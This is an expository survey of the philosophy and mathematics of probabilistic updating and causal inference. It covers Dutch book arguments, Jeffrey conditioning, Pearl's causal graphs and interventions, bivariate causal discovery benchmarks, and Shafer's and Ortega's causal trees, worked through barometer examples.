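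In 1992 Shafer was less strict about everyday evidence. He observed that Bayesians rarely condition on information as it arrives. They usually collect all their evidence first, then use part of it to set the initial probabilities and condition on the rest. He thought such an argument could be persuasive without a protocol, provided nothing had systematically biased the choice of what to condition on. The jailer's answer fails this test because the jailer never reveals whether Art will die. But Shafer admitted that the only obvious way to make "no systematic bias" precise was to give probabilities for how the information was chosen, which would again be a protocol.

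### The betting argument for updating

The best-known argument for conditionalization descends from de Moivre's bet. The philosopher David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It shows that anyone who plans to update in any other way can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives a version that fits the barometer. A trader posts prices for bets today, always equal to her probabilities. Tomorrow she will see whether the mercury falls, and on the following day she will post new prices according to a rule that everybody knows. Her probabilities today are those in the table, so P(S|L) is 0.80, but under her rule she will give a storm a probability of only 0.60 if the mercury falls. (Nobody finds out about the storm until all the betting is over.)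 Today a bettor sells her three tickets:

| Ticket | Her price |
| --- | --- |
| £100 if the mercury falls and a storm hits | £24 |
| £80 if the mercury does not fall | £56 |
| £20 if the mercury falls | £6 |

She pays £86 in total. If the mercury does not fall, she collects £80 and has lost £6. If it does fall, she collects £20 on the third ticket, and the first ticket now pays £100 if there is a storm. The bettor buys that ticket back at her new price of £60. She has received £80 in total and has again lost £6, whether or not there is a storm.

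If her rule gave a storm a probability above 0.80, the bettor could make the opposite trades. At exactly 0.80, no such scheme exists, because any later bet at that price has the same effect as some combination of bets made today, and her prices today satisfy the rules of probability.

The bettor has to know what the trader may observe. The exact assumption, as Gallow states it in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, is that the things the trader might learn are mutually exclusive and that she is certain to learn one of them. "The mercury falls" and "the mercury does not fall" meet both conditions.

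"Bob will die" and "Carl will die" are not mutually exclusive, because both are true if Art has the pardon. If Art conditions on whichever he hears, he is the one who loses. Beforehand he values a ticket that pays £60 if he has the pardon at £20, and sells it to the bettor. Afterwards he values it at £30 and buys it back, so he is £10 worse off whatever the governor decided. Gallow reports a related problem raised by Matthias Hild. If Art knows that his probability will be 1/2, it seems he should adopt 1/2 now. But conditioning on either name would then take him from 1/2 to 2/3, and the same reasoning would take him from 2/3 to 4/5. By repeating it, he could approach certainty that he will live.

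A Bayesian can again reply that Art also learns *that* the jailer named Bob, and the jailer's two possible answers are mutually exclusive. Gallow doubts that evidence always includes a fact of this kind, since people can react to evidence without being able to tell that it is all the evidence they have.

Gallow draws a broader conclusion from a thought experiment. An object is a sphere or a cube, and green or blue, but it is not a blue cube. A visitor will either feel its shape in the dark or see its colour through a small opening. Before she goes in, a friend truthfully tells her which two things she might learn. By the betting argument, she must condition on "green" if she learns it when the options were "green" and "blue", and on "sphere" if she learns it when they were "cube" and "sphere". But if the options were "green" and "sphere", which can both be true, conditioning on whichever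 she learns leads to a certain loss.

The visitor may receive the same evidence in the first and third cases, yet the betting argument requires conditioning in one and rules out a general policy of conditioning in the other. Gallow concludes that anyone who thinks rational people must avoid guaranteed losses must also accept that the right response to evidence depends on what else a person might have learned. Conditionalization, as usually stated, mentions only the old probabilities and the evidence received. Gallow's conclusion therefore supports Shafer's demand for a protocol, although Gallow's own target is the betting argument.

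Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected instead to the betting, arguing that the trader would see the loss coming and refuse to trade. Skyrms replied that refusing today does not help if she still intends to follow her rule later. When the mercury falls, the bettor can offer her £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a storm, and she will accept. By her present probabilities that ticket will be worth £80, so she expects to lose £20 if the mercury falls. The probability of that is 0.30, which makes her expected loss today £6, the same amount as before.

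Skyrms agrees with Levi and Maher on two other points. First, the argument does not establish that people need a rule for updating. If the trader has no fixed plan, the bettor does not know in advance which trades to make. People who change their minds may still lose money on every outcome, for example by paying 60p for a £1 ticket on a storm and later 60p for a £1 ticket on no storm, but nobody could have planned that loss. Second, rationality does not require avoiding certain losses in every case. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. He should not decide now that the song would be good evidence of safety just to make his later belief agree with conditionalization. David Christensen has questioned whether a loss spread over different times is a sign of unreasonable belief.

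### When the order of evidence matters

Ordinary conditioning gives the same result in either order. Someone who learns L and then S first discards the outcomes outside L and then those outside S. Learning S first leaves the same outcomes, those in L ∩ S, with the same probabilities. (The order may itself be informative, as when a jailer chooses which name to give first, but the model then needs events that describe the order.)

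In 1965 Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. Suppose the observer glances at the barometer at dusk, thinks the mercury may have fallen, and raises P(L) from 0.30 to 0.50. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on L and on not L, and averages them with the new weights:

P*(B) = 0.50 × P(B|L) + 0.50 × P(B | not L)

For a storm, this gives 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.086, or about 0.44. When the new weights are 1 and 0, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

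Suppose the observer then hears a rumble that may be thunder and sets P(S) to 0.50. Since storms and falling mercury tend to occur together, this also raises P(L) to about 0.54. If the rumble comes before the glance and the observer sets the same two values, P(L) ends at 0.50 and P(S) at about 0.54.

| | At the start | L set to 0.50, then S | S set to 0.50, then L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
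| Only L | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Only S | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| P(L) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| P(S) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such revisions give the same result in either order exactly when neither changes the probabilities that the other adjusts. Here each revision changes the other's probabilities. For example, setting P(L) to 0.50 moves P(S) from 0.30 to 0.44.

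Several philosophers have considered this a defect in Jeffrey's rule because they think the same two pieces of evidence should support the same conclusion in either order. Marc Lange answered in 2000 that the two sequences do not contain the same evidence. In Cassell's summary of the defence (*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, 2019), reversing the order of the revisions does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them.

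The example supports Lange. A glance that comes first raises P(L) from 0.30 to 0.50. If the rumble has already raised P(L) to 0.44, a glance that then brings it to 0.50 must have been much less convincing. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, calls it "profoundly mistaken" to represent what someone newly learns by the probability they end up with, because that probability also reflects what they knew before. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

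A better measure is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The first glance raises the odds of L from 3/7 to 1, a factor of 7/3. The weaker glance after the rumble multiplies them by only about 1.26. If the glance and the rumble each have a factor of 7/3, P(L) and P(S) both end at about 0.65 in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Hartry Field showed in 1978 that matching factors are enough to make the order of the evidence irrelevant. Jeffrey later tried the simpler ratio of new to old *probabilities*, but Wagner points out that this can fail. The first glance multiplies P(L) by 5/3, and multiplying a probability of 0.70 by the same ratio would give about 1.17, which is too large to be a probability.

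Field also interpreted the factor as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the stimulus would then push the probability towards 1. An observer who looked repeatedly at the same dim barometer, with a factor of 7/3 each time, would go from 0.30 to 0.50, 0.70 and then 0.84. Wagner replies that Field's mathematics does not depend on this interpretation. If the factor measures only what is new, another look in the same light has a factor close to 1. Jeffrey's rule does not supply the factor, however, so the observer has to judge how much of each look merely repeats the last one.

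## Graphs and interventions, 1980s to 2009

From the 1980s on, computer scientists, philosophers and statisticians developed a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. Someone who sees the mercury in a barometer fall can condition on that observation, but someone who pushes the mercury down by hand needs a different calculation, because its position then depends on the hand and no longer on the weather. The researchers drew causal assumptions as arrows between variables and worked out what the arrows imply for observations and for interventions.

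### Arrows and factors

Pearl traces the arrows to the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who published the method in 1921. If X is the severity of a disease and Y the severity of a symptom, Wright would write

y = βx + u,

where β is the strength of the disease's effect on the symptom and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra allows anyone to rewrite this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom determined the disease. Wright therefore added a diagram with an arrow from X to Y and none from Y to X.

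Pearl also writes that the "syntax of probability calculus does not permit us to express" the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. P(disease | symptom) is the probability of the disease when we observe the symptom, but the calculus has no separate expression for how likely the disease would be if something produced the symptom.

Pearl's notation starts from a directed graph, which has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The graphs in this section are acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X may influence Y directly, rather than only through other variables in the graph.

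A graph also gives a recipe for the joint distribution, which is to take the probability of each variable given its parents and multiply the results. For the barometer, let A be the event that air pressure is low, with arrows from pressure to the mercury and from pressure to the storm. Then

P(A and L and S) = P(A) × P(L|A) × P(S|A).

The product rule alone would give P(S | A and L) as the last factor. We can drop L because the graph has no arrow from the mercury to the storm. The full table for three yes-or-no variables needs seven separate numbers, while the factorised version needs five. If the graph had an arrow between every pair of variables, the factorisation would be the product rule again, which holds for every distribution. This is why Pearl locates the causal assumptions in the *missing* arrows.

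The recipe works for a causal graph only under the assumption of the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable, given its direct causes, to be independent of every other variable it does not affect, directly or indirectly. Reichenbach's screening off is a special case. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its direct causes and some background factors, and the background factors of different variables are independent.

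The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways the condition can fail. The modeller may have left out a common cause, mixed two populations, or collected data in a way that favours certain cases. For example, if attractive people and intelligent people are both more likely to appear on television, the two traits will be negatively correlated among people on television, even if neither affects the other. Distant quantum particles are also an exception, as they were for Reichenbach.

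Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed a similar theory of causal graphs, defended the causal Markov condition by pointing to randomised trials. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug, finds that the drug and recovery are correlated, and concludes that the drug works. That conclusion assumes that the drug and recovery would have been independent if the drug had no effect, which is the condition applied to a single arrow.

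### Which graphs the data can tell apart

A chain and a fork can produce exactly the same joint distributions, as the calculation for Reichenbach's theatre company showed. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a test for graphs of any size. They call two graphs equivalent if every joint distribution that fits one of them also fits the other. Their theorem is that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have

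1. the same links, ignoring the direction of the arrows;
2. the same unlinked colliders.

A collider is a variable with arrows pointing into it from two other variables, and it is unlinked if no arrow joins those two. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits Frydenberg with the theorem as well.

If three variables A, B and C have links between A and B and between B and C, the arrows can point in four ways. Three of the graphs, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, have no collider, so they are equivalent, and in all of them A and C are independent given B. The fourth graph, A → B ← C, has an unlinked collider and no equivalent, because A and C are independent until we learn about B.

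Applying the theorem to every acyclic graph on three variables gives this count:

| Links | Graphs | Sets of equivalent graphs | Arrows that the probabilities can fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | There are none |
| One | 6 | 3 pairs | None |
| Two | 12 | 3 sets of three, and 3 colliders with no equivalent | Both arrows of each collider |
| Three | 6 | 1 set of six | None |

So the probabilities can fix arrows in only three of the 25 graphs.

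In the earlier cellar example, storms and burst pipes are independent, and either one causes a flood. Verma and Pearl's procedure first links every pair of variables that stays dependent whatever else one conditions on. It therefore links floods to storms and to burst pipes, but does not link storms to burst pipes. Conditioning on a flood makes storms and burst pipes dependent, so both links must be arrows pointing into the flood, which makes it a collider. The procedure does not use the events' dates.

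A collider can also determine the direction of arrows elsewhere in a graph. Suppose a caretaker often runs a pump when the cellar floods. In the records, pumping is associated with floods, but once we know whether there was a flood, knowing about storms and pipes doesn't help us predict pumping. If the arrow ran from the pump to the flood, pumping and storms would be unlinked causes of floods, and therefore independent. But the records include more pumping on stormy days, so the arrow must run from the flood to the pump.

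### What the collider takes for granted

These inferences also require faithfulness, the assumption that the variables have no independences except those that the causal Markov condition implies for the graph.

Without faithfulness, the cellar's probabilities are also compatible with a different causal graph. Suppose floods come first, on 37% of days. A storm follows 81% of floods and never occurs otherwise. On flooded days, the pipe always bursts if there is no storm and bursts with probability 0.10 if there is one. On dry days it never bursts. This graph has arrows from floods to storms, from floods to pipes and from storms to pipes, and it gives every combination of events the same probability as before. Floods make bursts more likely, storms make them less likely, and these influences cancel exactly, so storms and burst pipes are independent.

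Few people would believe this story, and faithfulness rules it out. Verma and Pearl cite an argument by Spirtes and colleagues that such coincidences are rare. If the probabilities in a graph come from a continuous range, the values that produce an exact cancellation have total probability 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares faithfulness to Ockham's razor because faithfulness selects a graph with two arrows over one with three that explains the data no better.

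But some systems have a mechanism that makes causal effects cancel. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a gene codes for a protein and also suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein, so the protein is present whether or not the first gene is active. Cartwright has argued that violations of faithfulness are widespread. Near-violations are also a problem, because a weak dependence is hard to distinguish from none when data are limited. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, note that real distributions often come close to violating faithfulness.

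Even with faithfulness, the same pattern of independences could appear if some unmeasured condition caused both storms and floods, and storms had no effect on the cellar. Verma and Pearl extend their graphs with a two-headed link for such cases. When hidden causes are possible, the collider rules out floods as a cause of storms but does not establish that storms cause floods.

### Setting a variable

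Pearl writes do(X=x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. In his models, each variable has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its parents and background factors. To calculate the effect of do(X=x), which he defines by this operation, one replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this deletes all arrows into X. In the factorised formula, it removes the factor for X and puts the value x into the remaining factors. The idea of simulating interventions this way goes back to economists, including Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

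The definition assumes that someone can change one mechanism without disturbing the others. Putting the barometer in a refrigerator, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, nearly does this. Lowering the air pressure would also bring the mercury down, but it would not be an intervention on the mercury alone, because pressure affects storms independently of the mercury.

Three causal models reproduce all four probabilities in the original barometer table.

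- **The mercury drives the storm.** The mercury falls on 30% of days. A storm follows with probability 0.80 if it falls and 6/70 if it does not.
- **The storm drives the mercury.** Storms hit on 30% of days. The mercury falls with probability 0.80 if there is a storm and 6/70 if there is not.
- **Pressure drives both.** This is the model from the discussion of Granger's test. Pressure is low on 37.5% of days, when the mercury falls and a storm hits, independently, with probability 0.80 each. On other days neither happens.

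Now suppose somebody forces the mercury down every day. If the mercury causes storms, they still depend on it in the same way, so the probability of a storm rises to 0.80. If storms cause the mercury to fall, the intervention removes the only arrow in the graph, and the probability of a storm stays at 0.30. If pressure causes both, pressure is still low on 37.5% of days, so the probability of a storm is 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.30.

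Nobody at the station can force a storm, but the models also predict what would happen if someone did. In the table, do(L) means forcing the mercury down and do(S) means forcing a storm.

| | Mercury drives storm | Storm drives mercury | Pressure drives both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(S given L) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(S given do(L)) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P(L given S) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
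| P(L given do(S)) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The two rows for observation are the same in every model, so watching the mercury and the weather for longer would not help to choose between them. The rows for intervention differ. Lowering the mercury with a refrigerator would test whether it drives the storm, but could not distinguish the other two models, which both predict 0.30. To distinguish those, the station would have to produce a storm or measure the pressure.

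In this notation, Pearl's sentence that symptoms do not cause a disease becomes P(disease | do(symptom)) = P(disease | do(no symptom)).

Pearl calls an effect identifiable, under a set of assumptions, if every model that satisfies the assumptions and has the same observed distribution gives the same value for the effect. The barometer table alone does not identify the effect of forcing the mercury down, because one model that fits the table gives 0.80 and another gives 0.30. If the graph is correct, has no hidden common causes and includes only measured variables, every effect is identifiable. For example, the two stories about kidney stones that illustrated Simpson's paradox have different graphs, with the arrow between treatment and stone size reversed, and Pearl's formula gives the right comparison for each.

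### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians use a different notation, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for experiments and Donald Rubin extended in 1974. It gives each unit, such as a patient or a day, one outcome for every treatment it might receive. For the barometer, let S₁ record whether a storm would hit on a given day if the mercury were down, and S₀ whether one would hit if the mercury were up. The difference between P(S₁) and P(S₀) is the average effect of the mercury on storms. P(S₁) equals P(S given do(L)).

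Each day reveals only one of the two. On the 30% of days when the mercury falls by itself, S₁ is whatever happened, assuming that a forced fall would have had the same result as a natural one. The probability of such a day is 0.24 with a storm and 0.06 without. On the other 70% of days, S₁ is unknown. P(S₁) could therefore be anything from 0.24, if none of those days would have had a storm, to 0.94, if all of them would. The table on its own cannot narrow this range, which includes both of the earlier answers, 0.80 and 0.30.

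Neyman and Rubin's approach takes potential outcomes as basic, without defining them further, while Pearl derives them from a causal model. To find S₁ for a particular day from the model, one keeps that day's background factors, replaces the mechanism that sets the mercury and calculates whether a storm occurs.

Some questions about potential outcomes go beyond any experiment. Suppose that equal proportions of patients die with and without a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill just as many others. A trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without the drug. (The causal hierarchy theorem, which belongs to a later dispute, generalises such gaps.)

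### Direction from two variables

A search for colliders needs at least three variables. With only two, X and Y, there is nothing to condition on. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) point out in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* that the graphs X → Y and Y → X are then equivalent. In the 2000s, researchers found that they could sometimes choose between the two graphs by making assumptions about the form of the mechanism.

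Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) show in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, one can always write Y as a function of X and noise that is independent of X. The noise can be the rank of Y among all cases with the same value of X, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every rank is equally likely whatever X is, and X and the rank together determine Y. The same construction works with X and Y exchanged, so the direction can be identified only if the modeller restricts which functions are allowed.

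Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proposed the additive-noise model in 2009:

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X.

Here the noise can shift Y up or down, but the noise must have the same distribution at every value of X. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues had worked with a narrower class, in which f is a straight line and X and E are not both normally distributed (Gaussian). Programs based on this model are called LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model".

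For a small example, suppose the day's rainfall, X, is 0, 1 or 2 centimetres, each with probability 1/3. Groundwater, E, independently adds 0 or 1 centimetre, each with probability 1/2. The depth of water in the cellar is Y = X + E. In this direction, the depth is half a centimetre above or below its average for that rainfall, with equal probability, whether the rainfall is 0, 1 or 2. Going backwards, from depth to rainfall, gives a different pattern:

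| Depth (cm) | Probability | Possible rainfall (cm) | Distance from the average rainfall at that depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 above or below |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 above or below |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2 | 0 |

A depth of 0 or 3 determines the rainfall exactly, but a depth of 1 or 2 does not. The noise in the backward direction therefore depends on the depth, whatever function is used. An additive-noise model fits only from rainfall to depth, so the method correctly identifies rainfall as the cause.

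That conclusion still does not follow from the probabilities alone. A mechanism that turned depth into rainfall according to the backward table, with noise at some depths and none at others, would produce the same joint distribution. Mooij and colleagues accept this and present the preference for the additive-noise direction as an empirical assumption rather than a theorem. They justify it on the grounds that a mechanism in the other direction would need a special match between the distribution of the cause and the way the effect depends on it.

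The method fails when the relation is linear and everything follows a normal distribution. Let X be rainfall measured from its average, with variance 1, and let Y = X + E, where E also has average 0 and variance 1. Y then has variance 2. Applying the formulas that Mooij and colleagues give for this case, one can equally well write

X = 0.5Y + E′,

where E′ has variance 0.5 and is independent of Y. Both directions are linear, both have independent normal noise, and both give the same joint distribution. They disagree only about interventions. If somebody pumps in water until Y is 4, the rainfall still averages 0 when rainfall is the cause, whereas the reversed model predicts an average of 2.

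A curved relation can restore the asymmetry even with normal noise. Mooij and colleagues plot an example in which Y is an S-shaped function of X (the hyperbolic tangent) plus normal noise. The distribution of Y given X only shifts as X changes, while the distribution of X given Y also changes shape as Y changes. Hoyer and colleagues proved that the direction can be identified from this kind of asymmetry for almost all additive-noise models.

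### How well the methods work

Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, list what such methods assume. The assumed form of the mechanism must be correct, there must be no feedback or common cause, the observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and the case must not be an exception such as a linear mechanism with normally distributed noise. They tested what happens when an assumption fails, using simulated data in which X always caused Y. For each setting, they generated 100 data sets of 3,000 observations each.

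DirectLiNGAM, a widely used program, fits a straight line in each direction and chooses the direction in which the leftover errors depend less on the predictor. It chose correctly every time when its assumptions held. When both variables were normal, its choices were close to chance, with X → Y in 45% of the data sets and Y → X in 55%. When the relation was moderately curved, with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1, it chose the wrong direction every time. Rerunning the program on random resamples of the data did not reveal the error, because every resample gave the same wrong direction.

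Prakash and colleagues suggest testing each direction separately and allowing the answer "inconclusive". Their procedure gave that answer every time in both failing cases. However, it has less power than DirectLiNGAM. When the noise differed only slightly from normal, it found the right direction in 70% of data sets, compared with 96% for DirectLiNGAM.

Real test data are harder to find because the causal direction must already be known. Most researchers use the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues collected. The set now has 108 pairs from 37 domains, including the altitude and temperature of cities and the age and height of people. The direction of each pair is based on expert knowledge. In the original tests, the additive-noise method, one of the best overall, had an accuracy of 63%, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing.

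Some later figures are much higher. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% on 99 pairs with a model that lets the cause change the spread of the noise as well as its centre. However, research groups choose different pairs and settings, and some let their methods skip hard cases. In *One Ruler*, a preliminary working paper, Stienstra (2026) compares several methods under one rule, with no tuning and an answer required for every pair. One of them, SLOPE, chooses the direction that gives the shorter description of the data. Its published accuracy of 82.4% excluded the pairs it had left undecided, and the same code scored 77.2% when an answer was required for every pair.

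*Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) applied two versions of a test to 98 of the pairs, both based on the curved additive-noise models described above. The table shows the paper's results beside Stienstra's.

| Method | Tested by | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive noise, two versions | *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* | 54% and 66% |
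| File compression | Stienstra | 75% (weighted) |
| SLOPE | Stienstra | 77% (weighted) |

The weaker additive-noise version did little better than chance. The best methods do better than chance, but with only about a hundred pairs, the differences among them mean little. The 95% confidence interval for file compression, for instance, runs from 63% to 85%.

That method is Stienstra's own and is deliberately crude. It sorts one variable by the other, feeds the result to an ordinary compression program, and chooses the causal direction that gives the smaller file. Its success suggests that high scores may not depend on a good theory of causation. In a check on reversible relations without noise, where neither direction should have an advantage, the method was right only 28% of the time instead of the expected 50%. Stienstra attributes this to the rounding of the data. The benchmark may also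 reward irrelevant features of the measurements. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) warns that the benchmark's causes are more often discrete than its effects, so a program could gain points by picking the variable with fewer distinct values as the cause.

The Tübingen pairs also don't test the methods on the harder case in which neither variable causes the other, because in every pair one does. This excludes pairs like the mercury and the storm, which a program that has to choose between two arrows would get wrong either way.

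## Formal structures that add time or cause to a set of outcomes, 1996 to 2026

Causal graphs and potential outcomes both start from a list of variables. Other authors added time or cause directly to Kolmogorov's set of outcomes. One construction adds a branching history, another an order on selected events, a third a separate distribution for every possible intervention, and a fourth a division of the outcomes into factors.

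### Event trees

*Causal Logic* (Shafer, 1998) presents a theory of causation based on event trees, which Shafer had developed at length in his 1996 book, *The Art of Causal Conjecture*. The trees resemble those in his argument about protocols, but they show how events may unfold before an ideal observer, regardless of what any particular person hears.

An event tree is a probability tree without the probabilities. Each point in the tree is a situation, and reaching it counts as an instantaneous event. In Kolmogorov's terms, an outcome is a complete path through the tree, and an event is any set of such paths. If S is a single point and T is an event that may happen at several points, exactly five relations between them are possible. In the examples, every storm floods the cellar.

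| Relation | When S happens, T ... | Example of S | Example of T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S refines T | happens at the same moment | A hailstorm breaks | A storm breaks |
| S requires T | has already happened | The caretaker pumps out a flood | The cellar floods |
| S foretells T | must happen later | A storm breaks | The cellar floods |
| S forbears T | remains possible but uncertain | Air pressure drops | A storm breaks |
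| S diverges from T | cannot happen | The day ends without a storm | A storm breaks that day |

In each of the first three rows, every path through S also passes through T, so S, as a set of paths, is a subset of T. In the fourth row the two sets overlap, and in the fifth they have no paths in common. The tree distinguishes all five cases, but set relations distinguish only three, because they don't show whether T comes before S, with S or after S.

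When S can also happen at several points, more than one relation may hold. Shafer describes a shopper who wants wine, cheese and apples and has time for two shops. The greengrocer sells all three, the cheese shop sells cheese and wine, and the wine shop sells only wine. Let S be buying wine and cheese in the same shop, and T buying apples. The shopper may buy the apples before S, after S or in the same purchase.

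Shafer does not call any of these relations "cause", because different authors had already used the word for several such relations and he thought reserving it for one would mislead people.

Probabilities make the trees more informative about causes. A tree for the original barometer might branch first on the mercury and then on the storm. In this tree, the probability of a storm rises from 0.30 to 0.80 when the mercury falls, which makes the mercury look like a cause. But a modeller may refine a tree by adding detail, provided that the old and new trees agree on the probabilities they share. A finer tree could branch first on air pressure. The probability of a storm would then reach 0.80 as soon as the pressure dropped, and the fall of the mercury would not change it.

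The finer tree also splits the situation "the mercury has not fallen" in two. In one part the pressure is low and a storm has probability 0.80, while in the other the pressure is normal and a storm has probability 0. Shafer uses a similar case to argue that a later event does not always have a single probability in a situation, because its probability may depend on details that only a refinement would specify. He also doubts that adding detail would give every event a stable probability. A tree can thus describe causes without defining them in terms of probability, but the modeller has to know where to stop refining.

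### One probability space, several orders

In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2015) observes that Shafer's trees can represent rich causal structures but lack a definition of intervention. Ortega adds one and restates the trees in terms of Kolmogorov's sets.

The new ingredient is a collection of selected events, called realisations. For a finite set of outcomes they follow three rules:

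1. The whole set of outcomes is a realisation.
2. Any two realisations either have no outcome in common or lie one inside the other.
3. If one realisation lies inside another, the rest of the larger one is a union of realisations.

A fourth rule deals with infinite sequences. A realisation precedes any other that it contains. Events in any probability space can contain one another, but containment represents causal order only among those selected as realisations. Ortega gives each realisation a probability relative to every other. Given a realisation, those that precede it have probability 1 and those incompatible with it have probability 0. The probabilities of the branches at any point add up to 1, and probabilities multiply along a path. Ortega calls this structure a causal space.

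A causal space determines an ordinary probability space, but a probability space does not determine a causal space. In the barometer example, selecting the whole set, L, "not L" and the four single outcomes puts the mercury first, while replacing L and "not L" with S and "not S" puts the storm first. Both selections generate the same sixteen events with the same probabilities. The rules allow 26 different trees for four outcomes, including one that first separates the outcomes where L and S both happen or neither does from those where only one happens, and another that separates all four outcomes in a single step.

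The choice of tree matters when somebody intervenes. To bring about L, Ortega finds every point where some branches can still lead to L and others cannot, sets the probability of those that cannot to 0, and scales up the rest in proportion so that they total 1. In the tree that starts with the mercury, the only such point is the root. After the change, the mercury is certain to fall, and a storm follows with probability 0.80. In the tree that starts with the storm, the change comes at the two points after the storm is settled, so a storm keeps its probability of 0.30. These probabilities match those from the graphs for the same two directions of influence. None of the 26 trees gives the right probabilities for the case in which air pressure influences both the mercury and the storm, because the four outcomes do not record the pressure.

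Ortega uses an experiment with two urns to explain why ordinary conditioning would be wrong here. The left urn holds three black balls and one white, and the right urn holds one black and three white. Somebody may secretly swap them, with probability 1/2. Under the rules, the player should then take the left urn with probability 3/4 if there was no swap and 1/4 if there was. A player who cannot see the swap cannot follow these instructions, so she just takes the left urn. If she conditioned on "left", her probability of a swap would drop from 1/2 to 1/4, and she would have learned something about the past from her own uninformed choice. Removing the branches for the right urn leaves the probability at 1/2. She gets evidence only from the next draw, and if the ball is black, the probability of a swap falls to 1/4. Ortega notes that the same restriction was already in the game trees that John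 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 for players who cannot see earlier moves.

A tree can also represent uncertainty about the causal order itself, which a single acyclic graph over the mercury and the storm cannot do. Suppose a visitor thinks it equally likely that the mercury drives the storm and that the storm drives the mercury. The tree branches first into these two hypotheses, and the mercury and the storm then appear in opposite orders in the two halves. Watching the weather leaves each hypothesis at 1/2, because both halves give the same probabilities. If the visitor instead pushes the mercury down and a storm follows, the probabilities change. The storm had probability 0.80 under the first hypothesis and 0.30 under the second, so the first now has probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30), or about 0.73. Ortega works a similar barometer example with other figures and reaches 2/3.

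### A distribution for every intervention

Ortega's definition allows only a countable set of realisations, and Park and colleagues add that it does not seem to allow two quantities to influence each other. Their own construction, also called a causal space, lists the effects of interventions rather than deriving them from an order.

The outcomes must be combinations of values of separate components, such as the state of the mercury and the state of the weather. A single roll of a die shows the reason for this requirement. Forcing the die to land on six reduces the probability of a five to 0, but that is arithmetic and tells us nothing about causes. For every group G of components, the modeller then specifies a kernel, written K_G(ω, A). This is the probability of the event A after somebody forces the components in G to take the values they have in the outcome ω. There are two axioms:

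1. K_∅(ω, A) = P(A). Forcing nothing leaves the original probabilities alone.
2. K_G(ω, A ∩ B) = 1_A(ω) × K_G(ω, B), whenever A concerns only the components in G. The factor 1_A(ω) is 1 if ω belongs to A and 0 if it does not.

The second axiom ensures that a forced component really has the value somebody forced on it. For the barometer there are four groups. The first axiom fixes the kernel for the empty group, which is the original table. The second fixes the kernel for both components together, since forcing both leaves one outcome with probability 1. Two kernels remain:

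| What somebody forces | Both | Only L | Only S | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury down | a | 1 − a | 0 | 0 |
| Mercury up | 0 | 0 | b | 1 − b |
| Storm | c | 0 | 1 − c | 0 |
| No storm | 0 | d | 0 | 1 − d |

The axioms allow a, b, c and d to be any numbers from 0 to 1, whatever the original table contains. If the mercury drives the storm, a is 0.80, b is 6/70, and c and d are both 0.30. If the storm drives the mercury, a and b are both 0.30, c is 0.80, and d is 6/70. If neither affects the other, all four numbers are 0.30.

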